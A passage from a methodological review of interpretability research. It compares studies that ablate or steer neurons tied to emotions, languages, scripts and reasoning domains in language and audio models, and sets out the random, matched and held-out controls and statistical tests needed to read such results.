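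A shared ability shows up only if the matrix has a column for another task that needs it. Without the finance column, the mask that impairs number reading would look specific to weather.

One can compare a mask's effect on its own category with its effects on other categories (along the row) or with other masks' effects on the same category (down the column). Some categories may be easier to damage because the model's margins on them are small, which affects the row comparison, and some masks may do more damage to every category, which affects the column comparison. Li and Subramani compare down the column, and Han and colleagues do both. The two comparisons give the same result when averaged over a complete matrix.

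### Emotion neurons in three audio models

The emotion study by Zhao and colleagues is a full example of this design. It covers three models that take speech as input (Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3). Its three datasets of emotional speech are IEMOCAP (acted dialogues), MELD (clips from a television series) and MSP-Podcast (podcast recordings). All three datasets include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, plus a fifth emotion, which is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two.

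For each model, dataset and selector, the researchers chose 0.5% of neurons per emotion and zeroed them while the model classified held-out clips. Each emotion has 200 test clips in IEMOCAP, 200 in MELD and 500 in MSP-Podcast. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the three datasets, with the self-effect before the slash and the cross-effect after it. Random masks have only one figure because they have no target emotion.

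| Model | Random | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.3 | −7.6 / −7.3 | +1.0 / 0.0 | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.5 / +1.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.5 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −11.7 / +0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.1 | −34.6 / −35.3 | −6.5 / −1.9 | −15.2 / −2.0 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

MAD and ConAct produced a clear diagonal in all three models. LAPE produced only a weak one, and only in Audio Flamingo 3. LAP picks the neurons that fire most often, and masking them caused general damage in two models. In Audio Flamingo 3, it cut average accuracy from 54% to about 18%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Masking 0.5% of neurons can therefore leave a model unable to do this task, depending on which neurons are masked.

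The ConAct results for Qwen2.5-Omni also look partly like a response bias. Zeroing an emotion's neurons lowered accuracy on that emotion by 13.5 points and raised it on the other four by an average of 1.75 points. Since the test sets are balanced, these gains offset about half of the loss, and overall accuracy changed by only (−13.5 + 4 × 1.75) / 5 = −1.3 points. The pattern was strongest on MELD, where accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the targeted emotion and rose by an average of 3.4 on the others.

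One would expect this if the mask made the model less likely to name the target emotion regardless of the input. In the other two models the offsetting gains were much smaller, so bias is a less obvious explanation there. The matrices give only the accuracy for each emotion, and $d'$ can't be calculated from that alone. A confusion matrix, which counts every answer given for every emotion, would show whether bias explains the result.

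The steering results agree with these findings. Amplifying the ConAct neurons raised accuracy on the target emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, and lowered it on the others by 0.4 to 0.7. Overall accuracy would rise by about 0.1 points in each model. Amplification evidently makes the model choose the target emotion more often, which supports a causal link between these neurons and that answer but is only weak evidence that they help the model recognize the emotion in the audio. Raising the steering strength increased the gains on the target emotion but also began to affect other emotions.

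### Steering without knowing the answer

Targeted steering also uses information that the model doesn't have. To measure the self-effect for anger, the researcher amplifies the anger neurons on clips already labelled as angry. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried three methods that don't use the label:

- 2-Pass runs the model once, then amplifies the neurons for whichever emotion it chose and runs it again.
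- Mix amplifies the neurons for every emotion, but gives more weight to emotions whose neurons are already more active on the clip.
- Union amplifies the neurons for all five emotions equally.

The table shows the change in average accuracy over the three datasets at the highest strength tested, which doubles the activations (for Mix, this is the maximum).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
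|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Pass | +0.5 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Mix | +0.9 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Union | +0.3 | −3.2 | +1.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the neurons for different emotions interfere with one another when amplified together. This could explain the poor results of Union, but not those of 2-Pass, which amplifies one emotion at a time. If a mask always pushed the output towards its emotion, 2-Pass would strengthen the answer the model had already given and accuracy would stay the same. But Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP fell from 64.6% to 60.6%, so amplifying the neurons for an emotion must sometimes have pushed the output away from that emotion. Some of the drop may be general disturbance, since amplifying random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on the same data.

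### Budget, data and transfer

In Qwen2.5-Omni, even small masks produced a diagonal pattern of effects, and larger masks had stronger but less specific effects. The number of clips used to select the neurons mattered less than mask size. On MSP-Podcast, masks built from a small set of correctly answered clips had nearly the same effects as masks built from hundreds.

Transfer between datasets is a harder test, because a mask might depend on one dataset's speakers, recording conditions or labelling practices. The researchers selected neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni on one dataset and zeroed them on another. For the emotions that the datasets share, a diagonal appeared in every direction of transfer, which would be unlikely if the masks reflected only peculiarities of one dataset. The strength of the diagonal varied, and a mask could transfer well from one dataset to a second but poorly in the opposite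 direction.

Neutral speech transferred worst. Zhao and colleagues suggest that "neutral" may be the model's default output when it detects no emotion. If so, there might be no set of neutral neurons that transfers.

Zeroing the gate is the only form of ablation in the study. The matrix rules out one problem with zeros, since removing a constant signal needed for every emotion would hurt performance in every column. But it can't show whether zeroing removes information about an emotion or produces unusual values that push later layers toward a different one. Replacing the activations with their averages on the other emotions would help distinguish these possibilities.

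The matrix also has no columns for tasks other than emotion recognition, so it doesn't show whether an anger mask would affect transcription or whether the mask contains neurons that respond to any loud speech. Many of the selected neurons were in the first of the models' 28 layers, where they may respond to fairly simple properties of the sound. The others clustered mainly in layers 6 to 8 and 19 to 22.

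### Language or script?

A diagonal shows that a mask matters for items with a certain label, but those items may share several properties. Texts labelled "Hindi", for example, share a vocabulary, a grammar and a script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language neurons respond to script or word order by changing each separately.

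They applied LAPE to the same sentences in two forms, first in each language's own script and then automatically rewritten in Latin letters. Romanising a Hindi sentence leaves the words and their order unchanged. If the neurons selected for Hindi responded to the language itself, LAPE should select many of the same neurons both times.

The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the index was usually below 0.3, except for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. Even removing the accents from romanised text changed many of the selected neurons.

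Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. The Jaccard index stayed moderate to high across languages, and was often above 0.7 for those with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean. Most of the selected neurons therefore respond to particular characters or words, even when the sentence isn't grammatical.

New letters produce new tokens, which are bound to activate different neurons in the early layers. Verma and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain their result, because the sets of neurons remain different deeper in the model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap peaked at about 0.3 in the middle layers. The separation also persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. These models translated romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand the text doesn't explain the separation.

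The neurons for romanised text also had almost no overlap with those for English. Verma and colleagues conclude that romanised text occupies a separate region of the model's internal space. LAPE may have contributed to the low overlap. All the languages in the romanised run use Latin letters, so a neuron that responds to Latin script in general fires for all of them and doesn't count as selective. LAPE would therefore leave out the neurons that romanised Hindi and English are most likely to share.

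LAPE also keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, so a neuron that recognises Hindi in either script could narrowly miss the cut-off in one of the runs. The experiment is strong evidence that LAPE's selections depend on script, but weaker evidence that the model lacks a shared representation of a language across scripts.

The researchers ablated the neurons selected only for native-script text by replacing their activations with averages from another language. In Llama-3.2-1B, this raised English perplexity by 50%, while ablating the neurons selected for both versions of the text lowered it by 5%. Hindi perplexity fell to 31% of its normal value, which the researchers attribute to the model switching to fluent English. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the corresponding Hindi neurons raised perplexity almost eightfold. The neurons clearly affect the output, but it is hard to say what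 ability was lost when Hindi perplexity changed in opposite directions in two related models.

The results for word order are easier to interpret. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected from both normal and shuffled text multiplied perplexity by 2.8 in the smaller model. Zeroing those it selected only from normal text multiplied it by 1.08. The corresponding figures for English were 1.12 and 0.96, so the neurons that don't depend on word order again had a larger effect.

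The dependence on script supports Tang and colleagues' view that Chinese and Japanese share neurons because they share characters. Researchers could test other categories the same way, for example by applying the weather mask to reports without telltale words such as "forecast", or an anger mask to angry clips played at a lower volume. If the self-effect disappears, the label on the mask is too broad.

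### School subjects, languages and code

Some categories may be too similar for a model to have separate neurons for them. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared two sets of four categories using the same method. The first set divides school subjects into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second consists of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

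They scored a neuron by its share of activity in each category:

$$\sigma_{c,n} = \frac{M_{c,n}}{\sum_{c'} M_{c',n}}$$

Here $M_{c,n}$ is the average absolute activation of neuron $n$ in category $c$, measured at the input to the down-projection. A neuron that is equally active in all four categories has a share of 25% in each. The researchers excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, then zeroed the top 2% for each category. They subtracted the damage caused by a random mask of the same size. The ranges in the table cover three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

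| | School subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | none of 939,008 | 0.65–1.14% |
| Damage to the mask's own category | 0.121–0.181 (accuracy) | 1.82–3.37 nats (loss) |
| Average damage to other categories | 0.031–0.076 (accuracy) | −0.060 to +0.006 nats (loss) |
| Largest Jaccard index between two masks | 0.016 | 0.003 |

The matrix for languages and code shows very clear task-specific effects. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 5,000, but raised the loss on English text by only 0.013 nats.

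The average results for school subjects fit partial specificity better than none, although Armstrong and colleagues describe the matrices as flat. The accuracy figures are probably fractions rather than percentages, since a single question in most subjects is worth about half a percentage point. If so, applying a subject's mask lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. The self-effects are as large as those in the emotion study, but the cross-effects are larger. Part of the cross-effect came from the elementary-science mask, which lowered accuracy on all four subjects.

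The small overlap between masks doesn't help to decide whether the effect belongs to the task. The subject masks overlapped almost as little as the language masks, but their effects were far less separate. The score also limits overlap, because a neuron with a high share in one category must have lower shares in the others.

A simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activations with more than 85% accuracy, so the activations do contain this information, but it is spread over neurons shared with other subjects. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Chinese text and code consist of largely different tokens, so training repeatedly adjusts different neurons for each. Biology and physics questions share most of their words, so training adjusts the same neurons for both.

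This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Doing so would require training models on data divided in different ways. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers measured damage as loss for languages but as accuracy for subjects, and loss is often much more sensitive. The score may also put subjects at a disadvantage because, like scores based on firing probability, it favours neurons that are active throughout a text.

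Their test on school mathematics problems illustrates a shared ability. Masking the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points more than the random mask did, although the problems are written in English. Masking the English neurons had little effect in two models and lowered accuracy by 13 points in the third. The code neurons had looked specific to code in the matrix of languages and code. The test used only 150 problems and one random mask, but an effect of this size in three models is unlikely to be due to chance.

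### Tasks that share a kind of reasoning

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, which links each one to a different network in the human brain. In six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they ablated each task's neurons and measured the effect on the other 45 tasks. They excluded the effect on the neurons' own task because counterfactual ablation would almost certainly disrupt it. Their study therefore tests whether an effect belongs to a domain, not to a single task.

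On average, ablating a task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The table breaks this down by domain.

| Domain | Its neurons, on its other tasks | Its neurons, on other domains | Other domains' neurons, on its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20 tasks) | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Language (8) | −20.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
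| Physical reasoning (9) | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9) | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

Comparing the first and second columns of numbers shows how the same neurons affect different tasks, while comparing the first and third shows how different neurons affect the same tasks. Both comparisons clearly support the claim that the first three domains rely on separate neurons. For social reasoning, the differences are in the same direction but aren't statistically significant.

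Even within a domain, most of the selected neurons differ from task to task. The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two masks of equal size would therefore share about 23% of their neurons in the first case and 6% in the second. Specificity fell as the masks grew. In Qwen2.5-32B, raising the share of selected neurons from 0.05% to 5% increased the damage within domains from 15 to 43 points and the damage to other domains from 1.2 to 16.6 points.

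Since tasks in the same domain often use similar words, the neurons could be responding to vocabulary. To check this, the researchers grouped the tasks automatically, once by neuron overlap and once by prompt similarity. They scored each grouping from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match with the four domains). Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of prompt similarity scored 0.39. Wording may therefore explain part of the neuron overlap, but probably not all of it.

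They also applied the method to GPT-2, a small, older model that handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. There, the method separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too, although such a weak model may also represent the meaning of the prompts less well.

The format of the tasks may also influence the effect. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks and three of the nine social-reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question. If intervening on the physical-reasoning neurons hurt performance on those three social tasks more than on the other six, part of the effect would come from the format.

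### Neurons compared with larger components

Specificity also depends on what the researcher ablates. Li and Subramani compared MLP neurons with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks). Their six tasks include addition, Boolean logic, finding a colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard. They ranked the units for 1,000 examples of each task, kept the top 10% for each example, and built the task's mask from the units kept for at least half the examples.

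The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses to its own mask than to the other tasks' masks. For neurons, it averaged 29.4 points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. For whole components, it averaged 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP. Component masks greatly reduced accuracy, but another task's mask reduced it about as much as the task's own.

Removing whole MLP blocks causes general damage mainly because most tasks need the same blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the masks for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use different neurons within the same block. General damage from removing whole blocks is therefore not evidence against task-specific neurons.

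Neuron masks had the opposite weakness. On a typical example, only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons belonged to the task's mask, compared with 78% to 89% of the top-ranked components. So most of the neurons that matter for a particular addition problem don't matter for addition problems in general. In a task that asks which of two people receives an object, ablating the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged.

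A large gap can also hide considerable damage to other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% on the colour task and the two sets of science questions. Ablating another task's neurons still removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The masks averaged about 2,200 neurons, or 0.9% of the total. Features from a sparse autoencoder gave nearly the same specificity with about a tenth as many units, and were only slightly more consistent from example to example.

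### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. Han and colleagues treat an addition mask that also damages multiplication as evidence for a formal-reasoning domain, while Li and Subramani's measure would count the same damage against the mask's specificity. Li and Subramani found a large gap partly because most of their tasks have little in common. The easy and hard science questions were the only pair whose neuron masks overlapped much, and a set of only arithmetic tasks would probably have produced smaller gaps.

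The code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues found are consistent with this pattern. Han and colleagues placed code and arithmetic in the same domain because both engage the same brain network, and found that the two kinds of task share many neurons. Because the two studies used different selectors and different models, together they are more convincing evidence of a link between code and mathematics than either is alone.

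The results for school subjects and reasoning domains may differ because school subjects are divided by topic and reasoning domains by operation. A model may answer questions about biomedicine and history by recalling facts in the same way, but addition and predicting whether an object floats require different operations. A model could therefore have separate neurons for operations but not for topics.

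The two studies also selected neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that are more active in one subject, while Han and colleagues looked for neurons whose change in activation between two versions of a problem affects the answer. A neuron that is equally active in biology and physics, but influences the answer only in physics, would meet the second criterion but not the first. Model size could also matter, since the smallest model Han and colleagues used has more than three times as many parameters as the largest used by Armstrong and colleagues.

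The emotion results are a problem for the idea that separable neurons form only where the training data consists of different tokens. Angry and sad clips use the same language and the same prompt, yet their masks have largely separate effects. Angry and sad speech sound different, which may be enough for training to produce separate neurons. The threshold could also be responsible, since MAD and ConAct don't require 60% of a neuron's activity to fall in one category. Applying ConAct to the school subjects would show whether including neurons with weaker preferences produces a clear diagonal there too.

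## Random, matched and held-out controls

The self/cross matrix shows how one mask affects several tasks, but not whether a different set of neurons would have had the same effect. To test that, researchers keep the task fixed and change the mask. They must also choose neurons on one set of items and test them on another, because a mask can fit peculiarities of the items used to choose it.

### From random masks to matched ones

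The simplest control is to zero the same number of neurons, chosen at random. This tests whether losing that many neurons hurts the model's performance regardless of which ones are lost.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* shows why a loss in accuracy is hard to interpret without a random control. For each grammatical phenomenon, the researchers replaced the activations of the top 1% of units with an average value, and accuracy fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the loss did not depend on which units they chose.

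In many other studies, masking random neurons does almost no damage, so masking selected neurons can easily do more. Selected neurons usually differ from typical ones in several ways besides selectivity, and any of these differences could also explain the result.

Randomly chosen control neurons can be spread across layers differently from the neurons in the mask being tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, 55% of the single-language neurons found in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* are in the last four of 32 layers, whereas a random mask would have about an eighth of its neurons there. Models also depend on some layers much more than others. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports an extreme case in which six whole layers were removed at random from a small Qwen model. One of the five random sets included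 the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. Single neurons are much smaller units, but their controls also need to be matched by layer, with the same number of neurons drawn from each layer as the mask contains.

Neurons also differ in the size of their contribution to the residual stream. This contribution has length $|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$, so it can be large because the activation is large or because the output weights are. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They looked for neurons that are among the most active on four very different prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual problem. They count each row or column of the MLP and attention matrices as a neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found 90 "keystone" neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. The table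 gives accuracy on general knowledge before the slash and on mathematics after it.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% / 49.6% | 75.7% / 74.8% |
| Keystone neurons set to zero | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same number of random neurons | 70.6% / 48.6% | 74.5% / 68.8% |
| Random neurons from one type of matrix (range over six types) | 70.2–71.8% / 45.0–49.8% | 74.0–79.5% / 62.8–76.4% |
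| Neurons with the largest weights | 67.6% / 29.5% | 45.2% / 10.8% |
| Each keystone neuron replaced by a random one from the same layer and matrix | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The general-knowledge questions have four options, so a score of zero is worse than guessing, and the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Ji and colleagues had to remove about 144,000 random neurons, roughly a tenth of the model, to get the same collapse in Llama.

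The row for large weights matters most for finding task-specific neurons. In Qwen, zeroing neurons with large weights lowered scores by 30 points on general knowledge and 64 on mathematics, while zeroing random neurons lowered them by one and six. If a method for selecting mathematics neurons happened to favour large weights, the researcher would see a large drop from zeroing the selected neurons and little drop from zeroing random ones, and could easily mistake neurons of general importance for mathematics neurons. Comparing the selected neurons with a control set that has similar weights would reveal the mistake.

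The last row instead tests whether the zeros themselves caused the collapse. Replacing a keystone neuron's activation with a neighbour's still removes the keystone neuron's own signal, and the collapse still occurs, so the zeros were not the cause. Testing whether other neurons in those layers matter as much would require zeroing the neighbours and leaving the keystone neurons unchanged.

### Matching the size of the push

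The same intervention can change the residual stream by very different amounts when applied to two neurons in the same layer, even if their output weights have the same norm. For example, if both norms are 0.5 and the activations are 3 and 0.2, zeroing the neurons changes the residual stream by 1.5 and 0.1, respectively. To make the changes similar in size, the researcher can either choose control neurons whose normal contribution is about as large as that of the tested neurons, or shift the control neurons' activations further.

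*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses the second approach. Its method selects neurons whose values differ between languages, so replacing those values with their off-target means changes them a lot, and the size of the change alone might explain the damage. To test this, the researchers drew random neurons from outside all the selected sets, with the same number in each layer. They shifted each one by as many of its own standard deviations as the matching language neuron had moved, usually about two, and repeated this with three random draws.

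In Llama-3.1-8B, the random neurons raised the loss in the target language by 0.013 on average, about 1% of the 1.198 increase from the language neurons. They also raised it by 0.013 in the other languages, so their effect wasn't language-specific. In SmolLM3-3B, the random neurons raised the loss in the target language by 0.010 and the language neurons raised it by 1.395.

Shifting each neuron by the same number of standard deviations doesn't fully equalise the effect on the residual stream. Two standard deviations is a shift of 1.0 for a neuron whose standard deviation is 0.5 but only 0.1 for one whose standard deviation is 0.05, and the output weights differ too. Halving the shift about halved the damage from the random neurons, to 0.006. If damage keeps growing in proportion, the language neurons would need to have changed the residual stream about 90 times as much as the random neurons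 to explain the gap, which seems unlikely. Reporting the actual change in the residual stream for both sets would show whether they did.

To build a matched control for the weather mask, the researcher could take each neuron in the mask, list the neurons in the same layer that belong to no mask, keep the 20 with the most similar average contribution $|a_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert$, and pick one at random. Repeating this gives as many matched masks as the test requires. Also matching firing probability on weather items and on the other topics would be a mistake, because the control neurons would then be as selective as those in the mask. Detecting a constant signal like the one in the capital-city study still requires replacing activations with values from other inputs, because no matched set can reveal it.

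### How many random masks

A permutation test treats the selected mask as if it were one more random draw and asks how high it ranks. If $T$ measures the damage and the researcher has $R$ random masks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T_{\text{selected}}\}}{R + 1}$$

where # counts the random masks that do at least as much damage as the selected one. The 1 in the numerator stands for the selected mask itself, so $p$ can never be zero. With five random masks, the smallest possible value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the weather mask does a hundred times as much damage as any of them. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random masks, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. With 320 masks the minimum is 1/321, or about 0.003.

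By this standard, the displacement control's three random draws could not give a p-value below 1/4 for any one language. The evidence comes from the size of the gap between the selected neurons and the controls, and from the selected neurons doing more damage in all seven languages. If the languages were independent and either outcome were equally likely in each, that would happen once in 128 times.

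Permuting labels takes less computation than drawing new masks, because it needs no further runs of the model. Han and colleagues shuffled the assignment of their tasks to the four domains 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between damage within and across domains. For the language domain, the p-value was below 0.0001. This test shows that the damage depends on the domain, but not that masking the selected neurons does more damage than masking others would. It also needs enough categories. With four topics, there are only 24 ways to pair masks with topics, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

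### Random masks that hit essential neurons

Many researchers instead report how many standard deviations the selected mask's damage lies above the average for random masks. This works if the damage from random masks roughly follows a bell curve, but it often doesn't.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how a 1.5-billion-parameter code model represents elements of Python such as `for` loops. He generated prompts that use each element in its normal role and prompts where the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. He then selected the 5% of neurons (7,373) whose activation rose most in the normal role, relative to their ordinary variation. For 16 elements, he zeroed these neurons and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token.

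At the last of three training checkpoints, the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than the average random set of the same size, and they exceeded that average for 14 of the 16 elements. But when Wilam compared each element's neurons with 320 individual random sets, they raised the loss more than every random set for only eight elements at the last checkpoint and two at the earliest.

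A few of the random sets did severe damage because they happened to include neurons that the whole model relies on. The standard deviation across random sets grew as Wilam drew more of them, so he stopped using it as a unit of measurement.

For example, suppose five of the 352,000 neurons in the news model are essential, and each mask contains 0.5% of all neurons. A random mask then has a 2.5% chance of including at least one essential neuron. With five random masks, there is an 88% chance that none does, in which case random ablation looks harmless. With 320 random masks, about eight will include an essential neuron and do severe damage. If all eight do more damage than the weather mask, the weather mask's p-value is 9/321, or 0.028, even if its neurons are as specific as the researcher thinks.

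The mean is therefore a poor summary of results from random masks. In the layer-removal example, the five random sets have a mean perplexity of about 41,000, which is not close to the perplexity of any one set. The median and the individual values are more informative.

If the researcher uses the self-cross gap as $T$, random masks that hurt every topic equally no longer outrank a weather mask that mainly hurts weather items. Wilam's comparison uses only the loss at each element's own positions, so it can't separate specific from general damage. Some of the damage is probably general, because many of the selected neurons also belong to the sets for many other elements.

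His results also support matching controls for size. When he measured each neuron's ordinary variation more crudely, by pooling all kinds of token and position, the selected sets included more neurons whose activations were large merely because of where they were read. Picking these larger neurons made the cruder selection look better, with the median damage above the random average rising from 0.40 to 0.73 nats.

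### Testing several masks at once

Testing more masks raises the chance of a false positive. If a study runs independent tests on four masks that have no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches $p < 0.05$ is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Holm's method corrects for this. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

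The correction raises the number of random masks needed. For any result to pass, $1/(R+1)$ must be no larger than $0.05/m$, so

$$R \ge \frac{m}{0.05} - 1$$

For Wilam's 16 elements, this means at least 319 random sets, and he used 320. All eight elements that beat every random set remained significant after the correction, which would have been impossible with 200 sets. Four news topics would need 79 random masks, and the 25 cultures in the culture study would need 499. If a researcher tries several selectors or layers and reports the best, those attempts also count towards $m$.

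### Uncertainty over items

Using more random masks doesn't make up for having too few test items. If every mask is tested on the same 50 weather reports, even a thousand masks can't show whether those 50 are typical.

Verma and colleagues use paired t-tests to compare targeted and matched random ablation across 100 sentences. These tests support conclusions about new sentences, but not about new random masks. A study needs evidence for both, because a targeted mask could have a larger effect than one unusually weak random mask on every sentence, or a larger effect than many random masks on only a few unusual sentences.

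For accuracy, the useful figures are how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* patched each language's neurons and measured accuracy in that language on a multilingual reading test. Of 6,300 answers, 612 became wrong and 301 became right, a net loss of 4.9 percentage points. The paper applied McNemar's test, which calculates how likely an imbalance at least this large would be if each changed answer were equally likely to go either way, and got a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

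In the other languages, the new method's masks turned 153 right answers wrong and 161 wrong answers right, while LAPE's masks turned 409 right answers wrong and 381 wrong answers right. The average change in accuracy is close to zero for both methods, but LAPE changed two and a half times as many answers.

The filter on correct answers belongs in the recording step, not in the final test. If the test includes only items that the unmodified model gets right, an intervention can't raise the score. LAPE's 409 losses in other languages would then look like real damage, because the test would miss the 381 gains that nearly cancel them.

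A confidence interval is more useful than a p-value for judging the size of an effect. Suppose the weather mask turns 36 of 200 weather items from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 20. With 50 items and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2 to 26.

These calculations assume that items are independent, which they aren't if several come from the same article, speaker or template. Wilam built his prompts for each element from eight basic structures and varied the names and surrounding code. Two sets of prompts built from the same eight structures gave such similar results that the difference between them understated the real uncertainty, so he computed intervals by resampling whole structures instead of single prompts. A researcher whose items come from news articles could resample whole articles.

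Reusing items causes a similar problem. In the reading test, each question appears once for every mask from another language. For SmolLM3-3B, pooling those answers gave a p-value of 0.007 for an average loss of just 0.15 points in the other languages. The researchers consider this significance overstated because the questions are repeated.

### Choosing neurons and settings on separate data

The top neurons in a ranking look more selective than they are, just as the best of several steering strengths looks better than it is. If no neuron prefers any topic and the errors in the scores are normally distributed, the top 0.5% of neurons will still score 2.9 standard errors above zero on average. With a standard error of one percentage point, the neurons in the mask will seem to fire almost three points more often on weather items. On new items, the difference will average zero.

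If a researcher picks neurons because ablating them hurts performance on certain items, measuring the effect again on those items will also exaggerate the neurons' causal importance. Choosing the number of neurons or the layer based on results on the test items can inflate the effect too. For example, Ji and colleagues found their keystone sets by enlarging a ranked list until removing the listed neurons crippled the model, and they measured the collapse on the same benchmarks. This reuse matters little when performance drops to zero and removing random sets of equal size doesn't cause the same drop, but it could easily produce a difference of a few points.

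It is safest to split the items three ways. The weather researcher might use 200 items per topic to choose neurons, another 100 to choose the budget and strength, and a final 200, used once, for the reported result. With little data, the researcher can use cross-validation instead, dividing the items into, say, four parts, making all choices on three of them, testing on the fourth, and repeating until each part has been the test set.

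How researchers split the data determines what kind of generalisation they test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects units on the first 500 sentence pairs for each phenomenon and tests them on the other 500. This controls for chance effects of individual sentences, but both halves follow the same patterns. The distribution-aware study selected neurons on Wikipedia text and tested them on both held-out Wikipedia text and a separate collection of translated sentences. Loss rose more on the translated sentences (1.69, compared with 1.20 on Wikipedia), so the neurons weren't specific to encyclopedic style.

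Selection also needs its own chance level, because the architecture and the prompts produce a good deal of overlap between selected sets before the model has learned anything. Two random 5% sets of neurons share 5% of their members, but when Wilam selected neurons twice in an untrained model, using two sets of prompts, the typical overlap was 28%. After early training it was 84%. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) account for this when comparing grammar neurons across bilingual models by running the same selection on untrained models with the same random seeds and using that overlap as the baseline.

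### An audit of 17 models

Wu and colleagues applied several of these controls to 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and some familiar kinds of result weakened or disappeared. They first looked for single neurons that respond to a concept such as Paris. They measured each neuron's selectivity with d′, the difference between its average activation with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used to find the neurons and about 2 on held-out data. For several concepts, the held-out d′ was lower than for made-up concepts with no real content.

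They also selected neurons for Chinese and English using 32 sentences per language, and tested them on 12. When they ranked neurons by activation times gradient, zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. This could suggest that models have dedicated neurons for Chinese but usually not for English.

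The contrast changed when Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons in nine models by the difference in activation between the languages. Each language then showed a significant effect in seven of the nine. They describe the asymmetry as reversed, but these counts suggest that it mostly disappeared. There were only 12 test sentences, so a missing effect may also reflect low precision. The firmer result is that, with the original ranking, each mask did relatively more damage to its own language in all 17 models when the two masks were considered together.

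The third result concerns steering vectors, which add a direction to the whole residual stream. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer under a common procedure, which adds the unscaled vector at a fixed layer and strength and measures the probability of the first target token. But the vector's length varied between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same nominal strength produced a different relative change in each model.

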